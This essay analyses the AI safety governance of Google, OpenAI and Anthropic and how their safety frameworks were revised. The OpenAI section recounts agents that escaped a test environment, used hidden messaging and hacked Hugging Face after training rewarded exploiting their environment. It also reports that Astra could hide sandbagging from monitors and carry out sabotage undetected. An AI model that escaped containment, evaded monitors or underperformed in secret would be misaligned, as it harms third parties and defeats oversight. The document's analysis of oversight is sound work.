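Google has also revised its safety framework at shortening intervals. According to the dates Google DeepMind lists, the second version came 263 days after the first, from May 2024, the third came 230 days after the second, and version 3.1 came 207 days after the third. OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee has its own powers, was still using its April 2025 framework in September 2026. But Anthropic, which had a trust electing directors, had already reached version 2.2 of its safety policy when METR compiled its list. The number of bodies above management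 therefore does not explain how often a company revises its rules, probably because management writes most of these policies.

The revisions differ in quality. In Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), Google presented version 3.0 of the framework as an expansion of the risks it covered, and version 3.1 added the lower thresholds and stronger protection against theft by insiders. These changes kept the framework closer to what models could do. In February 2025, by contrast, Google adapted its AI Principles to a new market by removing a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Fourteen months later it took on the same sort of work that the pledge had addressed, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

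In *Building for our AI future* (April 2024), Google announced that it was moving some of its responsibility teams into DeepMind to bring them closer to where it built its models. In September 2026, it planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some employees feared the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about the team's access.

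The review team moved closer to colleagues who defend Google's interests before governments and may not welcome a report that a new model is dangerous. However, distance from the people who build a model can make a reviewer more independent of them. It is too early to know whether the quality of the team's work has suffered. Management could make both moves quickly, without needing the consent of anyone whose main job was to protect the public.

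Quick decision-making did not lead to quick model releases, either. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed three deadlines and had not released it by 10 August. The engineers who spoke to Nolan mostly blamed a failure to prioritise coding the previous summer, when Google was focused on chat and protecting its search business. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) also noted the loss of several top researchers to competitors. These causes have little to do with the number of boards that must approve a release.

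The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan in August that Google's strongest released model trailed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. xAI and Meta each have a controlling founder and an ordinary board, while Anthropic and OpenAI have the most elaborate governance in the industry. If outside bodies slowed development much, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been behind.

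AI labs have sometimes published safety reports after releasing the models they describe. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. In February 2025, xAI had also promised to finish its draft risk framework within three months, but it took about six. Customers were already using both models before outsiders could judge whether the companies had been right to release them so quickly.

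### A parent's money and a controlling holder's power

The best argument for having a large parent is that it can afford delays. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that leading on models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without the best model because it has its own chips, cloud service and popular products. Google can pay for a delay out of its other revenue, without persuading investors to fund it for another year.

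In September 2026, a few weeks after its run of missed deadlines, Google held back its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would release it only to selected users for the time being. Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety. Google was in a hurry to catch up and had reason to release the model widely, so the restriction is real evidence for the defence. It is weaker evidence about governance, because management imposed the restriction and nobody else is known to have forced it.

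According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, the Starlink satellite internet service brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, while the AI segment lost $6.4 billion. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion over a full year, compared with total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. It can therefore profit from AI even when a competitor's model is ahead. But losses as large as the AI segment's also give SpaceX a reason to earn money from its own models soon, so a wealthy parent company will not always be willing to wait for its AI lab to make money.

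A large parent also has lawyers, security engineers and compliance staff that a start-up would have to hire. Google tests its security by attacking its own systems, and its models benefit from protections built for its other businesses. It also has a reputation to protect in those businesses. Public anger can change company policy, though the effect can wear off. Google made its 2018 pledge on weapons after a backlash over a defence contract, and removed it seven years later.

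None of these advantages gives anyone inside the company the power to overrule its controlling shareholders. A compliance department can warn Zuckerberg or Musk, and may influence them, but it cannot dismiss them. Directors can refuse a request, but the controlling shareholder can then replace them. At Alphabet, Brin and Page would have to act together to control a vote, so each is a potential check on the other.

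A founder's voting control could also make a lab safer. If Zuckerberg withheld a profitable model for two years, no investor could vote him out, and he could resist a fall in the share price better than most boards. But the public would have to rely on one person's judgment staying good, and on employees whose jobs he controls telling him bad news. Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and share power with the trust, while Musk has to do neither and controls SpaceX's board for as long as he keeps most of the Class B votes.

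## OpenAI's release process and the July 2026 incident

Unlike Google, Meta and xAI, OpenAI has a committee outside management that can stop a release. But OpenAI's managers run the safety tests and make the first decision on whether to release a model, following a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a process built around releases gave staff little guidance on when to stop the model.

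### What the Preparedness Framework covers

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025 and covers severe harm, meaning events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

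OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly cause harm on that scale and if tests can measure it. The harm must also be new, in the sense that people could not already cause it with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three capabilities meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds:

| Tracked capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
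| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits significant security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for instance by cutting the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

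A model that reaches High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI studies five further risks without setting thresholds for them. Two of these are close to what happened in July 2026: a model pursuing a harmful goal for a long time without human direction, and a model undermining its safeguards.

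### From test results to a decision

The process for an ordinary release has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has decided in advance which score suggests that a model has reached a threshold.
2. The SAG, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the results. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a closer study, such as a laboratory experiment or an assessment by outside experts.
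3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff report on how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The SAG recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.
6. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

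The SAG only advises. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final word within the group. The leaders can also make a decision without the SAG, so it cannot block one by delaying.

The framework does not specify when anyone must consult the SSC. Its chair, Zico Kolter, mentioned a "final review" when he testified in Musk v. Altman, which suggests that the committee reviews models before release. The framework was written before the committee gained its own right to halt a release, which it has had since the 2025 restructuring.

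Like Google, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. However, it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Why testing was a weak point

The framework applies mainly to deployments. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI assesses a model during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage. The SAG decides doubtful cases. A research prototype was therefore covered only if somebody judged that it should be.

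*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that cybersecurity is the only tracked capability for which a High rating requires safeguards against the model itself acting against its developers' intentions. The requirement applies to "large-scale internal deployment", and the framework leaves open whether a test counts as deployment.

Testing a model can be riskier than ordinary use. To learn what a determined criminal could get out of a model, OpenAI's testers use a version that almost never refuses a request, and they give it the best available tools. In July 2026 they had also switched off some of the safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. The test was supposed to show which safeguards the model needed, so OpenAI was running the model at its most capable and least restricted before it knew what those safeguards were. Safety depended almost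 entirely on the test environment containing the model.

OpenAI had foreseen the danger, warning in its framework that models able to get past isolation or monitoring could undermine its ability to manage every other risk. But the same revision gave less priority to safety drills, because OpenAI preferred to continually attack its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Nobody has shown that a drill would have prevented the July incident, but drills can reveal whether staff know who may stop a test, and staff not knowing this was one of the problems in July.

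### 27 June: the test continues

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI wrote that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, although they should not have been able to do either. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

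OpenAI has not disclosed whom they were advising or who would have made the decision. The framework had no rule on when to stop a test. Its closest provision was a fast track for asking the SAG to deal with a rapidly developing risk, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it. Altman presumably had the authority to stop the test, but nothing published shows that he knew about it.

OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights for misalignment incidents", including who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. This suggests those rights were unclear in June. The responders may also have thought that suspicious activity was normal for a test of hacking ability.

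### 4 to 7 July: a crash and a restart

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders investigated the next day and found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day the agents were back on the internet.

By this point OpenAI's staff collectively knew enough to be alarmed. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July crash were not aware of it or of what it meant. They treated the crash as a security flaw in one server, which was a sensible way to repair the server but did not address the fact that the models had learned to look for a way out.

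The leaders resemble the overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has formal authority but does not know enough to use it well. The framework set no conditions for restarting a test after a security failure. OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart, or whether anyone consulted the SAG or the SSC.

### Disclosure and shutdown

The attack on Hugging Face took place mainly between 11 and 13 July. Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, unaware that its own models were responsible. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff realised on 20 July that the company's models were behind the attack, and the company disclosed this publicly on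 21 July.

The framework commits OpenAI to publishing test results for major releases but has no rule about disclosing incidents. OpenAI's managers therefore decided how much to reveal and when, subject to any legal requirements. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson said that the SSC was overseeing the company's review. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the warnings in May and June or the crash in July.

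OpenAI's leaders agreed to stop the work once they understood the problem, but stopping all of it took several days. On 20 July staff blocked the test from running. By 23 July they reported having shut down everything that used the prototype or related models, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the prototype. On 29 July staff shut down another version they had missed. The authority to stop a model is hard to exercise without a complete list of where it is running. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads that the company introduced in November.

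### OpenAI's account and its critics'

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It attributed the models' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible test questions, very persistent models and messages that led agents away from their assigned tasks. It accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It said the safeguards on its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

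Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's own dates support this view. Staff saw signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and the tests were running again each time the agents found a new way out.

OpenAI estimates that its newer system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company already had an earlier version of the system and did not apply it to these tests. It used that version mainly on internal coding agents and large training runs.

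OpenAI's training of the models also contributed to the incident, so the dates of the alerts do not fully explain it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have prevented this attack, but it would not have removed the agents' tendency to exploit their environment.

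Outsiders have not independently examined the most important human decisions. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. This period begins on the day the tests resumed and leaves out the advice on 27 June and the response to the crash, so the public must rely on OpenAI's description of both.

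*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI in July disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses these risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Its head of safety systems also announced his departure a few days before the attack. Neither the reported disbanding nor the departure shows that a lack of staff caused the incident, but both raise doubts about who was available to apply the framework that month.

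### Astra and the missing safeguards

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had no part in the attack (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). In this situation, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which the framework did not yet include. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that none of its models had reached that level and that it expected to update the framework before one did.

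Nobody in 2025 knew exactly what a Critical model would be able to do, so detailed safeguards written then might have been wrong. That was a reason to wait, but waiting also meant that OpenAI might have to write the standard in a hurry, when a valuable model depended on the result.

Progress was too fast for an annual review to be a reliable solution. In February 2026, OpenAI first deployed a model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, and six months later it could not rule out Critical. The framework's annual review was due in April. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a narrower framework for regulators but left the original unchanged. The LessWrong post had already pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

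Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a Critical standard. The company listed stricter controls for Astra, including isolated test environments, better protection for the weights and monitoring of every use of the model as an agent. It then paused only the internal work that did not yet meet them. If that list was sufficient, the framework allowed the rest of the work to continue. If the standard had to appear in an updated framework, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra.

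The wording favours OpenAI, because the instruction does not specify where the safeguards must appear, and the company had said only that it "expected" to update the framework first. Not For Private Gain still has good reason to object that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it already needed them. The standard was largely up to managers, and one written in advance would have limited what they could decide under pressure.

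The Critical threshold still had an effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first AI developer to publicly slow down a model specifically because of cyber risks. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise to act if capabilities outran safety. The incident had given OpenAI a separate reason to slow down, so it is hard to know how much the threshold would have achieved on its own.

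### 18 August: a new rule for stopping work

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding successful results. The largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

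The rule requires staff to have a reason to continue a test, whereas on 27 June the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. It lets the people who receive an alert decide, so they do not have to persuade a senior manager who knows less about it. They still have some discretion, and OpenAI has not explained who can overrule them. The company was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responded to an alert.

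Even with the rule, an agent could keep working for about an hour before anyone pauses it, because OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem.

These safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing costs of investigating the attack alone were probably between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to research may have cost much more, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

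### 28 August: training restarts

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It had published its technical report only two days earlier, which left outsiders little time to examine it and object before the run resumed.

Under the framework, Altman or his delegate was responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, with advice from the SAG. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the repairs had been subject to review through its usual safety governance. It described the roles of the SAG and the SSC but did not report what either had concluded. Because the SSC has less clear power over training than over releases, it might have struggled to keep the run stopped if management wanted to resume it.

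### The decision to release Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The company also judged the safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after first announcing that it could not rule out a Critical level.

OpenAI had some good evidence for its decision. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also used tests based on the July incident to check whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

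The company also limited access to the model's most dangerous abilities. It first let a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to expand access later. Internal deployment had its own approval step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, and go through a period of restricted use before most staff could use them as coding agents.

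The main evidence against the release concerned monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reported fears that Astra's design could make people lose the ability to follow what AI agents are thinking sooner.

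OpenAI replied that these failures came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules overall. That is a reasonable defence of one release, but OpenAI's new safeguards rely heavily on monitoring, so the company was accepting weaker monitoring while becoming more dependent on it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

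The public can examine the tests more easily than the decision to release Astra. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview gives the SAG's recommendation, names the person who approved the release or describes any review by the SSC. Kolter testified in May, before the attack, about the committee delaying two models, so his testimony cannot refer to how the committee handled Astra afterwards.

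### Rules outside the framework

On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, but it appears not to have published a new version by early December. Stokel-Walker was still describing the April 2025 process on 19 November. OpenAI has instead described its newer practices in separate statements.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI described making these documents amount to a safety case, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. It called its proposals initial guidelines and said it was working on a framework to codify them. The guidelines address the main weakness that the July incident exposed, because they apply to training without waiting for a planned release.

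OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November and set out separate controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the statement, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of giving the order. In July, shutting down the prototype and related models took several days.

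OpenAI has therefore changed its practice within weeks while leaving its main safety policy untouched for almost 20 months. Separate statements are quick to write and easy to correct, which suits a company still learning what works. However, management can withdraw a practice as quickly as it introduced it, and employees and outsiders have to work out which rules are in force and what happens if a newer statement conflicts with the main policy.

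OpenAI presumably followed the same procedure when it released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The SAG would have given advice, Altman or his delegate would have made the decision, and the SSC would have had a chance to intervene. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed what the SAG advised or whether the SSC asked for any changes.

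## Anthropic's rewriting of its scaling policy

OpenAI did not revise its main safety policy for almost 20 months while its practice changed. Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months. Frequent revision can keep rules suited to what AI models can do, but it also lets a company remove an obligation just before it would apply.

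### The promise to pause

The first version of the RSP defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each one to a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). As GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

If tests showed that a model would soon be able to help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to finish the next set of safeguards or stop. Because a model can gain abilities between tests, the policy also called for a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the dangerous level. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods.

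Anthropic could always revise its scaling policy, and it had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

### Changes to tests and thresholds, 2024 and 2025

Until version 2.0 of the policy took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic relied on tests it had specified in advance. The new version required the company to argue, using the best tests available at the time, that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a log of earlier changes, explains that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality.

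The same version corrected the threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Such a model would previously have needed stronger safeguards automatically, but would now only prompt more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold to have something in place while it learned more, and no longer thought this ability required ASL-3 safeguards. The new version also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

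When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some autonomy tests without amending the policy, left basic techniques out of some tests, and failed to design the tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these had made its models much riskier. In three of the four cases, its remedy included changing or clarifying the rule. This fits Adler and Borys's account of how enabling rules develop, in which a breakdown prompts a repair. But if a company changes its rules mainly where it has broken them, they will tend to become easier to comply with.

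In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels. That is a fair point, but Anthropic made the change less than two months before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model. The old commitment would have required it to have tests for ASL-4 ready by then.

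Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard had already excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most capable employees working for a foreign government. It now excluded attacks by any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

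Anthropic justified the change by saying that its main worry about biological weapons was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought people were more likely to get around the safeguards by tricking the public version than by obtaining stolen weights, and that few employees were capable of stealing them. This reasoning has a gap, because one insider who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded copy. Anthropic may still have been right about which danger was greater. But its argument didn't depend on any information that became available only in May, so the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or had run out of time to meet the standard.

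### The February 2026 rewrite

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, much as the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

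Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, a complete rewrite that it presented as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This applied whatever other developers did. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Most of the stricter requirements are among the recommendations, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

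Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

What remains of the pause promise depends largely on competitors. The main commitments concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research:

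| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
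| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close behind and at least one is careless | No specific commitment, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause when its own models needed to be safer |

Anthropic used the last situation to justify the rewrite, so the promise is weakest in the circumstances that the company considers likely.

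In exchange, the new policy requires more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. The reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that carry out large-scale research without human direction. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI's framework had no comparable rule when its research prototype attacked Hugging Face.

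The reports have already revealed a failure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months, affecting 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company downgraded a verdict from its February report as a result. The disclosure counts in favour of the new system, but it also shows that the first Risk Report was too positive about a safeguard that Anthropic was supposed to be maintaining.

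Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, it must also obtain one whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) asks, though that review may be private. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see a nearly complete version and have 30 days to comment, normally in public. They receive the report within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it, after the chief executive has approved it. Their criticism can embarrass Anthropic or lead it to reconsider, but the company does not have to wait for it.

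Anthropic also replaced some of its binding requirements with a public roadmap of goals. It grades its own progress on these goals and can change them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. Such goals can help staff get resources for safety work, but missing one does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything.

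### Four more revisions

Anthropic amended the new policy four times by July:

| Version (2026) | Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | The threshold for automated research could refer to researchers' productivity | It refers to the overall pace of AI progress | Readers found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, 29 April | The trust could not order an outside review | The trust can request one, must approve the reviewers and gets regular briefings | None |
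| 3.3, 26 May | A model crossed the upper weapons threshold if it significantly helped people make new biological or chemical weapons | It must be able to replace scarce specialists in the work | The new wording fits the threat better |
| 3.4, 8 July | All staff with regular clearance saw complete Risk Reports | At least 200 employees see them, and the rest see a lightly edited version | Some material was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

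Version 3.1 also made it explicit that Anthropic may pause when the policy does not require it. Version 3.4 changed the research threshold again. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, so models' effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

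Suppose chip shortages would have cut the yearly factor from nine to three, but AI systems doing research keep it at nine. AI has then doubled the speed of progress, because reaching a factor of nine would otherwise have taken two years. This does not cross the threshold in version 3.4, because the overall pace has not increased. Anthropic argued that progress in such a case would probably continue at the same rate rather than accelerate.

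That reading is sensible if the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic must obtain an outside review even if the trust has not requested one, and when the main commitments to delay apply, so a narrower definition can postpone both.

### Who approves a change

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose amendments, and Anthropic's board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but need not give advance notice.

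The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of Anthropic's staff, carries out the policy, approves decisions about training and releasing models, decides what unclear passages mean, and helps to rewrite the policy. Applying the rules helps the RSO see how to fix their defects, but the RSO could also reinterpret a rule or help rewrite it because it has become hard to satisfy. Employees can report suspected breaches to someone other than the RSO, and at least one director must receive any report about the RSO. A third party also checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

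The RSO and the chief executive normally approve Risk Reports and then inform the board and the trust. But if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This is a stronger check than Google's framework places on the same argument, and it may be partly why Bilanz described the trust as able to block important decisions.

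However, the board could delete this right, and it would only have to consult the trust first. The trust's defence is its majority on the board, but it lacked that majority when Anthropic adopted version 3.4 in July because of the vacancy. At that point Dario Amodei, who proposes amendments as chief executive, could have broken a tie in favour of his own proposal, though there is no sign that the directors disagreed about version 3.4.

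### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

In early 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the early results were worrying enough that the company held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before widespread internal use. That use began on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the RSP took effect.

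Because Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the RSP required Anthropic to publish an analysis of how the new model changed the risks. Experts documented their findings, colleagues commented, and the RSO made the final determination. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low and that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though it was less confident about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the objective tests, so the company had to rely on trends and its own staff's opinions of the model. It also admitted that, late in the process, it had discovered oversights that might have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

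On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to protect important software. The RSP did not require this, because its four thresholds cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misbehaving AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic stated in a footnote that the restriction did not result from the policy. The trustees reportedly advised on the release, but they have no role in Anthropic's account of its decision process, so there is no good evidence of what they recommended or whether it made a difference.

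Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public alongside the more restricted Claude Mythos 5, which was slightly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. When Fable 5's filters detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that with this safeguard, Fable 5 was about as capable as Opus 4.8 in cyber tests. The company had waited until the safeguard was ready before making a wide release.

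| Step | Did the RSP require it? |
|---|---|
| Reviewing Mythos Preview before internal use | No |
| Publishing an analysis of its risks | Yes |
| Deciding whether it had crossed a threshold | Yes, but the answer depended on judgment |
| Withholding it from the public | No |
| Filtering requests about biological weapons | Yes |
| Sending Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to a weaker model | No |

The most cautious decisions therefore came from management's judgment, while the written rules mainly determined what Anthropic had to assess and disclose. This reflects well on the managers, but it also shows how little the policy constrained them on that spring's most important danger. A different chief executive could have released Mythos Preview in April without breaching any threshold in the RSP.

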